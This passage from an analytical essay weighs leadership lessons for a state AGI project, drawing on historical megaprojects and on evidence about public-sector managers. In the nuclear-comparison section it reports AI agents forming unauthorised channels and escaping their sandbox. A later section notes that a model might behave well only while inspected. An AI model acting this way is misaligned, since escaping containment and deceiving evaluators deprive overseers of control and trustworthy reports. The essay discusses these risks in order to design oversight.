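Some evidence also suggests that the work was going better than the headlines implied. In September 1993 an Energy Department committee concluded that the work done so far was worth what it had cost and that the project had met all its main milestones, according to AIP's *DOE Committee Reviews SSC Cost and Schedule* (1993). But most of the work still remained, and the committee warned that it carried serious risks.

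*The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) emphasises deficits and the end of the Cold War, but by 2016 Riordan had concluded that the machine was too large and expensive for one country. Papers made public in 2014 had helped persuade him. In them, President Clinton's advisers warned against asking Japan for a billion dollars, because the request might seem to rank the collider above aid to Russia.

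He compares the Super Collider with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which found the Higgs boson. Lyndon Evans, a physicist with decades of experience with such machines, managed the CERN project. Its cost still rose by more than half between 1996 and 2009, and dozens of its magnets failed in 2008. But Evans had an experienced team, an existing laboratory and a governing council that shielded him from annual votes on whether to continue. Schwitters had none of those, so the comparison can't show how either man would have done in the other's place.

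Schwitters could have made sure the project had a working cost system from the beginning. That would have deprived its opponents of one of their best arguments, but it would not have made up the shortfall in foreign funding.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference audience that a supercomputer could simulate the whole human brain within ten years. He added that the model might send a hologram to talk to them. He already ran a project in Switzerland that simulated a small piece of a rat's brain, and he argued that scaling it up would lead to new drugs, better computers and an understanding of brain disease.

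Markram became the Human Brain Project's leader because his proposal won a funding competition, and nobody chose him as a manager. The European Commission was looking for "flagship" research projects that would receive about €1 billion each over ten years, and his proposal won one of two places in January 2013. His talent for selling a vision helped him win. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* reports that the Commission kept the names of the 25 jurors secret even after the decision.

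About half of the €1 billion was never guaranteed. Scientists would have to raise it from other funders, and the project's managers would then decide whether to accept those scientists. Markram therefore needed the goodwill of researchers he did not employ.

#### The open letter

He lost that goodwill within a year. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, published in *Nature*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) complained that a scheme to understand the brain was turning into an expensive database. The leaders had announced plans to dissolve the part of the project that studied cognition, and its 18 principal investigators resigned. On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter to the Commission, threatening to boycott the part of the project that depended on outside money. More than 800 people eventually signed it.

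Their objections were scientific as well as personal. Nobody had a full map of the brain's connections to guide a simulation, and the project had no clear biological hypotheses to test. Laurent signed the letter. Both authors had joined the project at the start despite their doubts, so they were not outsiders who had always wanted it to fail.

In *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, Marder (2021) describes hearing Markram speak in 2012 and feeling both captivated and frustrated. She objected, among other things, to his team's plan to average measurements from many neurons, because an average can behave quite differently from any real neuron. She also thought it was magical thinking to expect the model to work automatically if the biological data were realistic enough.

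#### Mediation and reform

Philippe Gillet became president of the project's board in September 2014. The next month the board started a mediation led by Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany, according to slides from the Human Brain Project (2015). Scientific American reports that 27 scientists reviewed the dispute and that all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point.

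The mediators found serious conflicts of interest. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board that divided the money among 112 institutions, and some of it went to their own projects. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards while reporting to them. He appointed members of the management team as well, according to a passage of the mediators' report quoted by Pesquisa FAPESP.

On 26 February 2015 the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A 22-member governing board took over. The project restored the research on cognition and required every group, including Markram's, to reapply for money every two years. Markram lost his place in the executive leadership.

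The Commission could have prevented much of this by insisting on ordinary rules before it paid anyone. Scientific American puts most of the blame on the Commission, and notes that it started to mention governance problems only after the letter. This criticism is fair, because a founder who believes strongly in a project should not decide how much supervision he needs.

#### What the project achieved

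The project ran until 2023 and did not produce a simulated human brain. Its own scientists list new findings about learning, vision, sleep and consciousness in *The coming decade of digital brain research*. In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac (2023) credits the project with about 3,000 publications and reports, as well as excellent brain atlases, but considers the results disappointing for the money. He observes that the project kept revising its objectives and the Commission kept changing the reviewers, so nobody could follow its performance from start to finish. Its early managers also filled 52 well-paid administrative posts before they had settled the science.

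Marder credits Markram's ambition with unintentionally provoking the whole field to argue about what it could achieve and how it should spend its money. She thinks neuroscience benefited from those arguments.

The Graphene Flagship, the other winner of the 2013 competition, developed a very thin form of carbon for industry, with the same funder and a similar budget. All of its sub-project leaders sat on its executive board, and it caused little controversy. Frégnac cites its final report, which estimates that the project delivered 60 to 70% of the applications it had promised.

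The graphene project had an easier goal than the Human Brain Project, so its governance may not fully explain why it did better. The graphene researchers were finding uses for a material that already existed, while the brain researchers had to fill large gaps in basic knowledge. The Human Brain Project still fell short eight years after its reform, which suggests that its goal was at least as big a problem as its leadership.

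### Comparing the four

Four chosen cases cannot establish what causes a programme to succeed or fail. These four are famous because they went unusually well or badly, and they differ in money, urgency, politics and difficulty as well as in leadership. Four yes-or-no features, such as whether a programme had paired leaders, can combine in 16 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The cases can still show that a supposed rule has exceptions.

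| | Leadership | Time in charge | Main check | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval Reactors | One director | Rickover: 33 years. Later directors: eight-year terms | Two departments and Congress | Safe reactors for ships |
| Warp Speed | A scientist and a general | First injections after seven months | The FDA | 300 million vaccine doses |
| Super Collider | A physicist, later with a manager from industry | Nearly five years | The Energy Department and Congress | A collider of a stated energy |
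| Human Brain Project | Markram and two colleagues | About 17 months, then a larger board | Very little before the letter | Simulating the brain, later revised |

Of these four programmes, Warp Speed gives the strongest support for pairing a scientist with a manager. The Super Collider eventually had both too, but the pairing made things worse for two years because Watkins had sent Siskin in to take control from the physicists. It worked better from 1992, when the physicist John Rees became project manager and got on well with Siskin. Two leaders probably need to accept the division of work between them, as Groves and Oppenheimer did. Rickover did without a partner, though he had decades to learn both the technical and the managerial work.

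Length of service does not separate the successes from the failures either. Schwitters had far longer than Slaoui and Perna needed. Rickover's long tenure was partly a result of his success, since Congress had little reason to abandon a man whose submarines worked. An eight-year term suits an organisation that will be building reactors for decades. If AGI arrived as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a director on such a term could easily still be in office after the job was finished.

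The Super Collider had plenty of supervision, but officials argued over individual salaries while nobody had a reliable figure for the total cost. The FDA was more useful because it made one important decision, based on evidence from the trials, that neither Slaoui nor Perna could make. Hastings-Woodhouse's oversight board would have a similar role in an AGI project. The Human Brain Project also had advisory boards, but Markram sat on all of them.

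A clear goal did not save the Super Collider, whose physicists knew exactly what energy they wanted. But clear goals made success easier to recognise in the Navy and in Warp Speed, because people could see whether a reactor drove a submarine, and trials could measure how many people a vaccine protected.

The economist Sebastien Laye wants to repeat this with AI. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), he proposes that the government define a target and set the tests for it. His target is a system that can do ten years of AI research in one, and he is certain that a well-coordinated effort could reach it within a year. This would give a director a much clearer goal than the congressional commission's shifting definition of AGI. But the target measures research speed, not safety. Warp Speed also had a regulator with an established way of testing whether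 the product was safe, whereas someone would first have to work out how to run a convincing safety trial for such an AI system.

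## How well do the bomb and the Moon landing fit AI?

People who want a state AGI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project. Some of their critics prefer the Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the Moon in July 1969. The choice of comparison affects who should be in charge, because James Webb, NASA's head for most of Apollo, had a very different job from Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project.

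### The case for Apollo

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) responds to the congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of America's annual output, which would be $100 billion a year today. But the military ran the Manhattan Project in secret to make one product, while civilians ran Apollo in public and developed technology with both civilian and military uses.

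Their main argument is that a secret military AGI project would arouse the same public suspicion as nuclear power. They count only 11 deaths from American nuclear power in 70 years, yet the public turned against it, partly because people associated it with weapons. They also think a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first, so their programme would pay for education, help for small businesses, power stations and safety research. It would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect.

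The argument about trust is persuasive, but an AGI project could not be as open as Apollo. A foreign engineer who read about the Saturn rocket still had to build one, whereas someone who stole a model could use it immediately. Chessen and Martell partly accept this, since they want the programme to protect expensive models from theft. Apollo had a single task, but they give their programme seven objectives, from better data to diplomacy with China. They don't say who should lead it, but the job would be more like a cabinet minister's than a project director's.

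### Webb and his deputies

Webb had been under secretary of state and then an oil company executive. He had tried to avoid running NASA because the job involved so much advanced science. According to NASA, President Kennedy told him it was a policy job. strategy+business' *Moonshot management* says he made all major decisions with two deputies, Robert Seamans and the aeronautical scientist Hugh Dryden. Webb himself gave priority to winning political support in Washington. Below them, George Mueller ran human spaceflight, and Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general, directed the Apollo programme.

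At its height NASA had 35,000 employees and more than 400,000 contractors, so other organisations held much of the knowledge Webb needed.

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Pure oxygen filled the cabin, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), a report by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, found that nobody had classed the test as hazardous, although NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen. Earlier spacecraft had used pure oxygen without trouble, and the committee blamed overconfidence.

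Thirteen months before the fire, Phillips had sent a damning review to the president of North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft. In the review, *Phillips Report*, Phillips (1965) complained of poor workmanship and of a rocket stage whose estimated cost had more than tripled. His team also found that the company revised its plans afterwards to match what it had achieved. Mueller had requested the review and added his own letter. Webb apparently did not learn of the review until after the fire.

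Congress didn't know either. Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review in February 1967 after a tip from a reporter, and NASA at first denied that it existed, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Mondale complained that NASA gave Congress too much engineering detail and too little information about management.

NASA testified that the problems Phillips had found did not cause the fire, but investigators never established exactly what ignited it. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy also pointed out that the spacecraft was on the production line when Phillips's team inspected the factory. Whatever caused the fire, a chief who relies on others for technical judgment has to hear when they are worried, and Webb did not.

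NASA then set up a flight safety office independent of the people running the flights, and Congress required a safety advisory panel. Brooke and Percy also suggested fixed rules for what NASA had to report, such as any projected overrun of 15% on a contract worth more than $20 million. An AGI project could have a similar rule for failed safety tests, so that the director would not have to decide whether Congress should hear about them.

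The fire delayed the first crewed flight from February 1967 until the second half of 1968, but it raised the programme's estimated cost by only $472 million, or about 2%. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline of landing before the end of the decade. The pause cost so little partly because engineers knew what to fix.

### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that AI policy relies too much on nuclear comparisons. She begins by comparing the heads of AI companies to the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning because the company heads also make dangerous decisions alone. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the company heads are unelected and answer to investors.

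Her second argument is about "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Governments keep these weapons in military custody, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely.

Both arguments are stronger against private labs than against a state project, whose director would answer to an elected president and would not have to sell anything. But the break-in at Hugging Face, which Gibbons uses as an example, is a concern for a state project too, because it happened during a test that a government laboratory could easily have run. OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed teams. They then left their sandbox to complete a task that its designers had thought impossible.

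Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, wants to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to AI, especially human accountability. Gibbons disagrees with him less than her title suggests. She thinks that if AI models threaten human survival, developers should control them as strictly as nuclear weapons are controlled, but she doubts that this is possible.

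Mint's October 2026 column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* objects that the government began and oversaw the bomb project, while private companies started and paid for AI. That fairly describes today's frontier models. But physicists outside the government had to alert Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, in a letter that Leo Szilard wrote and Albert Einstein signed. The US government also spent heavily on AI long before today's AI companies existed.

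### What is different about AI?

A successful test explosion proved that the bomb worked, and everyone could see when astronauts had reached the Moon, but there is no agreed way to tell when AGI has been achieved. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. A president could therefore tell the director to keep going indefinitely. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences believed that without a target date Apollo would have needed more and more time and money. Agreed tests of ability and safety are probably the best substitute for a date, though someone would have to replace the tests as models improved.

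Companies also hold most of the expertise and equipment. Groves and Webb relied on companies too, but those companies had no bombs or Moon rockets to sell until the government ordered them. The frontier labs already have models, customers and money. OpenAI's commitments to data centres alone average more each year than Apollo would cost today. Public money would therefore give the director less influence than it gave Webb. Having several labs to choose from would help, but a director who merged them would lose that advantage. Brooke and Percy suspected that North American had grown careless because it thought NASA had no other supplier.

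Groves made one product for one customer, but almost everyone could use AGI. Chessen and Martell call it a general-purpose technology and reject the idea of a "wonder weapon". Keeping AGI secret would deny it to hospitals and businesses as well as to enemies, and every government department could plausibly want access. The director would need a way to choose among departments, and would probably need the president's support to refuse any of them.

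An AI model may also act by itself. Unlike a hazard such as the oxygen in the Apollo cabin, it might learn which tests the engineers were running. Phillips found out what was wrong at North American by sending a team to look, but a model might behave well until the inspectors left. The director would need staff whose job was to look for deception, and would have to understand their doubts well enough to act on them.

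Finally, the director might have a duty to stop the project, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders to keep that option open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a national project that judged its work too dangerous could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Groves and Webb never had to consider anything like this. NASA delayed its goal after the fire, but nobody expected it to decide that landing on the Moon was a mistake.

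A state project might be easier to stop than a company's. When an interviewer asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused every lab, he replied that the companies would first need "things like antitrust exemptions", which the government could grant.

### The Pentagon's attempt at machine intelligence

The Strategic Computing programme is a closer comparison than the bomb or the Moon landing, because its goal was machine intelligence. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent just over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. It planned to develop chips, computers and AI software together to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people. Japan had announced its own advanced computer programme, and fear of a rival helped to win the money, as it had for the bomb.

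The fullest history is *Strategic Computing*, by Roland and Shiman (2002). DARPA commissioned it but never gave them full access to its records and then withdrew its funding, so they had little reason to flatter the agency and perhaps some reason to be hard on it.

The programme's founders disagreed about how to run it. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to back promising research and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted to promise particular products by particular dates. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes Cooper's success in selling the programme largely to his willingness to name those products. They were robotic vehicles for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and battle management software for the Navy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer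 technology*.

Cooper's approach won the money but caused trouble later. Work on the products started at the same time as the research they were supposed to use, so the engineers had to begin with existing technology. In November 1987 the robot vehicle drove itself at up to 20 kilometres an hour and passed its annual demonstration. DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project the next day, and one of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the contractor spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put on a show. Roland and Shiman add that fear of failing in public discouraged the engineers from trying newer ideas.

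DARPA dropped the vehicle's milestones and cancelled it the following April. The Army had never shown much interest in it. One officer, who misunderstood its purpose, complained that it would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

The programme's leadership changed often. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and Lynn Conway, who had joined to carry out their plan, left within months of them. DARPA had seven directors over the ten years, including an acting one, and the historians count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Jack Schwartz, who ran the computing office from 1987 to 1989, would not put more money into expert systems, which imitate a specialist's reasoning, because they were progressing slowly, even though the planned products depended on them. Stephen Squires, a later head, concentrated on making computers faster. By the time the programme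 ended in June 1993, fast computing had replaced machine intelligence as the goal. Hardly anyone noticed the programme's end, and Congress never demanded an account of the results.

Those results were mixed. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and the Navy received two useful planning systems. Supporters said a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything DARPA had spent on AI. But computer vision fell well short of what the robot vehicle needed, and nobody built a general-purpose expert system.

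Better leadership would have reduced the confusion, but probably would not have produced machine intelligence. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of the goals were premature. The programme also discounted neural networks, the technique behind today's frontier models. Carnegie Mellon later used them in a different vehicle, which reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. A director who stayed for the whole decade might well have made the same mistake. That is a good reason to fund some research outside the favoured approach, as Chessen and Martell propose.

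DARPA's programme is a better guide to leading research with an uncertain goal than to controlling a dangerous product. Its machines were too weak to escape human control, and $100 million a year gave the agency far more influence over researchers then than it would now.

### Which leadership lessons carry over?

An AGI project can divide the work as Webb did, with one person winning political support and others judging the technology. But warnings need a route to the top that doesn't depend on the managers responsible for the work. If a rule had required Phillips to send his review to Webb and the Senate committee as well as to North American, Webb and the committee would have known about the problems a year before the fire.

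Deadlines suit only some of the work in an AGI project. They are useful for building power stations and data centres, where engineers know roughly what the work involves. A fixed date for a new AI ability is more likely to encourage impressive demonstrations, as it did with DARPA's robot vehicle, and a fixed date for using a model would pressure the people testing its safety. Similarly, Groves's habit of committing money before he had all the answers suits buying land and chips, but not deciding whether to give a model more freedom.

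Continuity matters more for an AGI project than it did for Apollo. A new head of NASA could not have changed what counted as landing on the Moon, but each new leader at DARPA could change the programme's purpose. An AGI project should therefore have a written goal, and a director who wants to change it should have to explain why in public.

The director also needs written permission to stop, because no leader of the bomb project or the Moon landing succeeded by giving up the goal. Cooper's way of winning support would make that permission hard to use, since a director who had promised Congress AGI by a certain year would find it very difficult to say later that nobody should build it yet.

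## How much does a leader matter, and which qualities can be tested in advance?

Groves, Rickover and Webb all led successful programmes, but we can't tell how much each of them contributed, because nobody can rerun the programmes under someone else. Economists have come closer to an answer by studying jobs that many people have held in turn. Their estimates range from almost no effect to a very large one.

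### Leaders who died in office

Comparing results before and after a change of leader can mislead, because bad results often cause the change. For example, voters are less likely to re-elect a president in a recession. *Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying only national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of a heart attack has little to do with the economy. For the 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with usable data, it compares economic growth in the five years before and after each death.

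Average growth hardly changed, as one would expect if good leaders die about as often as bad ones. But individual changes were unusually large in both directions, and their variance, a measure of spread, was 31% higher than normal.

That figure is enough to estimate how much leaders matter. If they make no difference, the change between two averages of *T* years has a variance of 2σ²/*T*, where σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth. If they do make a difference, replacing one leader with an unrelated one adds 2θ² to the variance. Here θ is the extra annual growth under a leader one standard deviation above average, which means better than about 84% of leaders. Dividing the larger variance by the smaller gives

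*J* = 1 + *T*θ²/σ²

With *J* = 1.312, *T* = 5 and σ = 6 percentage points, θ is 1.5 percentage points a year. After a decade, that makes an economy about 16% larger.

Nearly all of this effect came from autocrats, for whom the estimate was 2.1 points. It was especially strong where no political parties or legislature restrained them. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Jones and Olken detected no change when democratic leaders died, though growth figures are noisy enough to hide a small one. If the same is true of an AGI project, a strong oversight board would make the choice of director matter less. That is a good trade-off for a government that isn't confident of choosing well, even though the board would also hold back a brilliant director.

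The study is less helpful for choosing a leader, because neither a leader's age nor their time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall after their death. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contribution of each national leader since 1950 separately and found that few of these estimates were statistically significant. So leaders can matter a great deal in general, even though economists still struggle to tell which ones did.

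### Managers who moved

*Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) studies Italy's social security agency, whose offices process claims for pensions, unemployment benefit and other welfare. The offices all follow the same rules and use the same software, and the agency counts the claims each one completes, weighted by complexity. Managers sometimes move between offices, partly because an anti-corruption law makes those in the main offices rotate every five years. Fenizia could therefore check whether productivity rose wherever a particular manager went.

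Fenizia found that a manager one standard deviation above average raised output per worker by 10%. The data covered 851 managers in 494 offices, though only about a quarter of the managers moved between offices. Differences between managers explained about 9% of the variation in productivity, a third as much as lasting differences between offices did.

Most of the gain came from having fewer workers, because older employees retired when a better manager arrived. Anecdotes suggest that good managers gave the prestigious tasks to more productive junior staff, and that the senior staff then left. The quality of the work did not decline. An AGI project could not count on the same result, since its most experienced researchers might well be the ones it most needed to keep.

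The World Bank's development projects are closer to the AGI project in that each has its own written objective. Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay (2013) analysed more than 6,000 of them in *Good countries or good projects* and found that the project manager's quality was significantly related to success. Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay (2015) extended the work to the Asian Development Bank in *Good Countries or Good Projects* and scored each manager by the success rate of their other projects.

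Managers whose other projects succeeded 88% of the time were 6 percentage points more likely to succeed on the next project than managers whose other projects succeeded 60% of the time. That difference is larger than the 3.6 points associated with a similar improvement in the country's policies, but much smaller than the 28-point gap in the managers' records, which is one standard deviation.

These figures are correlations, so the banks may have given some managers easier projects. The bias could also run the other way, since research cited by Fenizia suggests that the World Bank's best managers often work in countries that perform badly. The success ratings are also imperfect. Evaluators judge each project against its own objective, so a modest objective makes a good rating easier to get, and the project manager writes the first assessment. According to *Minding the Gap* (2023), researchers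 in this field regard the ratings as noisy but valid. Devpolicy's *New evidence on why some development projects fail* (2014) reports that all the country and project factors Denizer and colleagues measured together explained only 13 to 16% of the variation in outcomes.

### Why do the hospital studies disagree?

Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, found little sign that the chief executives of English public hospitals affected how their hospitals performed. These hospitals have 4,500 employees on average, and their boards choose their own chief executives. The study followed people who ran more than one hospital between 2000 and 2013, using measures of clinical results, finances and staff satisfaction. When a hospital did much better or worse under a chief executive, that person's next hospital typically did not do the same.

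Hospital boards evidently thought some chief executives were worth more than others. An executive at the 75th percentile of individual pay differences earned about 12% more than one at the 25th. Janke and colleagues rule out that the best executives looked ordinary because they went to the worst hospitals. They did find some evidence that executives needed more time to make a difference, or suited some hospitals better than others.

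In Chile, by contrast, changing how the government chose hospital chiefs appears to have saved lives. Until a 2003 law, senior officials could appoint more or less whom they liked, and 99% of hospital chiefs in 2004 were doctors. Under the new procedure, described in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025), the civil service advertises the post and an outside firm grades the applicants on a fixed scale. A committee then interviews the best applicants and shortlists three, and the responsible official chooses one. The law also raised the chiefs' pay by about 25%.

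Hospitals adopted the system at different times, so Muñoz and Otero could compare those that had adopted it with those that had not yet. Deaths in hospital fell by about 8% over three years. Before the reform, 2.6% of patients had died, so that is roughly two fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. Muñoz and Otero found no sign that hospitals were turning away sicker patients, or that a change of chief made a difference by itself. Results also did not improve when a hospital reappointed its existing chief on the new terms, so the money did not simply make people work harder. But better pay may have attracted better applicants, and Muñoz and Otero could not separate that from the effect of the new procedure.

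The English reforms gave chief executives more freedom and stronger incentives but did not set strict criteria for choosing them, whereas Chile changed the kind of person who got the job. If English boards kept picking similar people, a study would find little difference in their performance, even if someone from outside that group would have done much better or worse.

Pay affects who is in the pool of candidates. After Italy capped top public salaries in 2014, managers subject to the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, according to *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025). The most productive managers were especially likely to leave. The cap cut the productivity of public management by an estimated 2% and saved only 0.1% of the cost of public employment. An AGI project paying ordinary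 government salaries would compete with the frontier labs for leaders, so good candidates might not apply.

The hospital evidence is also divided on whether an expert should be in charge. Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, argues that experts run expert organisations better because they understand the core work. Her 2011 article *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* compared highly ranked American hospitals in three specialties and found that quality scores were about 25% higher where the chief executive was a doctor. But it compared them at only one point in time, and the difference may arise because prestigious hospitals find it easier to recruit eminent doctors.

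In Chile the reform mainly replaced doctors who had no management training, and the improvement came largely from new chiefs who had some. Among chiefs with that training, doctors did no better or worse than the others. Expertise may matter more in an AGI project, where the director would have to judge evidence about an unfamiliar danger, but the Chilean results suggest that expertise alone isn't enough.

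### How similar are these jobs to the director's?

| Evidence | Similar to the project | Different from the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and Olken | The leader may have great power and few constraints | A country has no single task |
| Fenizia | Government rules restrict hiring and firing | The work is routine and easy to count |
| Denizer and colleagues | Each project has a stated objective | The methods are mostly familiar, and many projects run at once |
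| Janke and colleagues | Expert staff, complex work and political targets | Many hospitals do much the same job |
| Muñoz and Otero | The government fills a senior post that affects people's safety | Deaths show fairly quickly whether a hospital is improving |

English hospitals are probably the closest match to an AGI project in size and complexity, and the evidence from them is a reason to be cautious about expecting a new director to transform a struggling project. But an AGI project would have no established procedures for its most dangerous decisions, so its head would have more room to do good or harm than a hospital chief.

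All five studies measure ordinary performance, and they would miss much of what makes a good director. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of disaster each year. A director who did nothing about it would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years safely, and one who halved the risk would have a 90% chance, so their records would usually look the same.

### What does the job require?

The decisions and dangers described so far suggest six criteria:

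- Technical judgement. The director will read safety cases by people who want permission to continue, and has to notice when the evidence is weak.
- The ability to build an organisation. Someone has to hire the staff, obtain the chips and electricity, and get rival teams to work together.
- Security discipline. The director has to follow the project's rules when they are inconvenient, and enforce them without driving away the researchers.
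- Candour in both directions. The president and the oversight board need to hear about failures, and staff need to know that reporting one won't end their careers.
- Willingness to stop, even after promising results to Congress.
- Little appetite for personal power, because the director would control a system that could help someone seize a government.

The criteria can conflict. Someone who is good at getting scarce materials out of other agencies, as Groves was, may not like being told that the work should pause. Unlike the other qualities, willingness to stop can be excessive. A director who halted the project at every alarm would lose the lead that makes long pauses possible, so a high mark should go to someone who stops when the evidence justifies it.

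### Is a good director enough?

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organization, applies a similar test to everyone in charge of a project. He drafted it in 2017 as a reply to an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like, and the institute published it five years later with little editing. His first condition is "trustworthy command", meaning that the people with legal and practical control of the code and the running AGI deserve to have it. The other five are keeping research secret, strong security, commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of alignment, and enough resources to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

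He grades each condition. Command reaches the lowest grade, "token", if the people in power neither oppose the very idea of aligning AGI nor want an AGI in every household. It is "improving" if a contract gives control of the AI to a closed group that understands alignment, rather than to the board. It is "adequate" if every board member understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and the board accepts that the technical leaders may have a way to erase the disks ready in case the board suddenly decides to publish the AI.

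His condition correctly considers the whole chain of command, because a careful director gives little protection if the president can quickly replace them with a reckless one.

But the erasure plan would be hard to defend in a state project. It lets technical leaders destroy public property to block a decision by their lawful overseers, and it is safe only if their judgement is better than the board's. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, staff can halt a run at once, but the board decides whether it stays halted. This offers some of the same protection without letting anyone make the final decision in secret.

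Whoever appoints the director would also struggle to apply Yudkowsky's standard. He thinks that people without a deep grasp of the problem can't distinguish useful paranoia from empty statements about risk. He wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares to get this right, with a partial exception for the researcher Paul Christiano. A president needs a test that doesn't depend on already knowing whom to believe. The standard also assumes that alignment is extremely hard. Someone who considered the difficulty unknown and changed course as results came in would fail the standard but might make a better director.

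Yudkowsky doubted that governments could meet his conditions. To earn even his token grade for commitment to the common good, a project must not answer directly to "Trump or Putin". By that standard, a cluster overseen by President Trump's AI czar would fail no matter who ran it. Yudkowsky also called a single global Manhattan Project with trustworthy command unrealistic and advised against trying to create one.

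The essay *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* argues that everyone with power in an AGI organisation, including leading engineers, must regard readiness to stop as one of their main duties. During a pause, staff with nothing to do may worry about losing their jobs and press managers to restart. Others may resign and continue the work elsewhere. The essay also describes biological laboratories where staff do as little safety work as they can get away with and leaders try to get the laboratory placed in the least demanding safety category.

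A selection panel can therefore ask a candidate who says they would stop to explain what several hundred researchers would do the next day, who would keep paying them, and how the project would prevent them from leaving for a rival. A candidate who has no answer probably hasn't thought seriously about stopping.

### What can interviews and tests predict?

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, a 2022 paper by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues, reviewed decades of research on hiring. It examined how closely applicants' scores on different selection methods correlated with their later performance at work. A correlation of 0 means the score doesn't predict performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

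Structured interviews came out best, at 0.42. In these, interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and mark the answers on a set scale. Tests of general mental ability scored 0.31, and unstructured interviews only 0.19. Some of these figures are much lower than earlier estimates. Employers see only the performance of people they hired, so researchers adjust for the applicants who weren't hired. Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier adjustments had often been too large.

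Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves a lot to chance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the applicant who scores higher of two in a structured interview is the better worker about 64% of the time. With an unstructured interview, the figure is 56%, not much better than a coin toss. A president who chose a director after a friendly conversation would be using one of the weaker methods available.

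Most of this research concerns ordinary jobs, where supervisors can rate many people doing similar work, but AGI projects have no comparable group of directors to study. The Chilean reform is useful because it used fixed criteria for senior posts, but pay also rose, so the effect of the criteria is hard to isolate.

A work sample would help test technical judgement. The panel could give each candidate a safety case with several planted flaws and an hour to question the people who wrote it. Assessing the other criteria depends more on what candidates have done before.

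| Criterion | Evidence to look for | How much it is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical judgement | Performance on a flawed safety case | A good deal |
| Building an organisation | What they built, and whether good people stayed | A good deal, allowing for luck |
| Security discipline | Vetting, and how they treated rules that slowed them down | More if it reveals breaches than if it doesn't |
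| Candour | Early reports compared with later results, and accounts from former staff | A good deal if the documents survive |
| Willingness to stop | Times they halted their own work at a cost | A lot, but few people have faced the choice |
| Little appetite for power | Times they gave up authority or accepted a veto | Only a little, because the opportunities were smaller |

A panel could check a candidate's candour by looking up their old progress reports to see whether they included the bad news. World Bank managers reported that 13.2% of projects were in trouble during the first half, but 26.0% ended with an unsatisfactory rating. Some projects must have gone wrong later, but Bulman and colleagues think excessive optimism was part of the reason for the gap.

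### Why look at conduct under pressure?

Every candidate will say that safety comes first, since saying so risks nothing and they all know the selection panel wants to hear it. A decision made years earlier, with money or a reputation at stake and no panel watching, is much harder to fake. Amodei's postponement of Anthropic's next training run is evidence of this kind because it delays a product. The evidence is weaker because he was publicly campaigning for a slower pace at the time, and the delay also helped his case.

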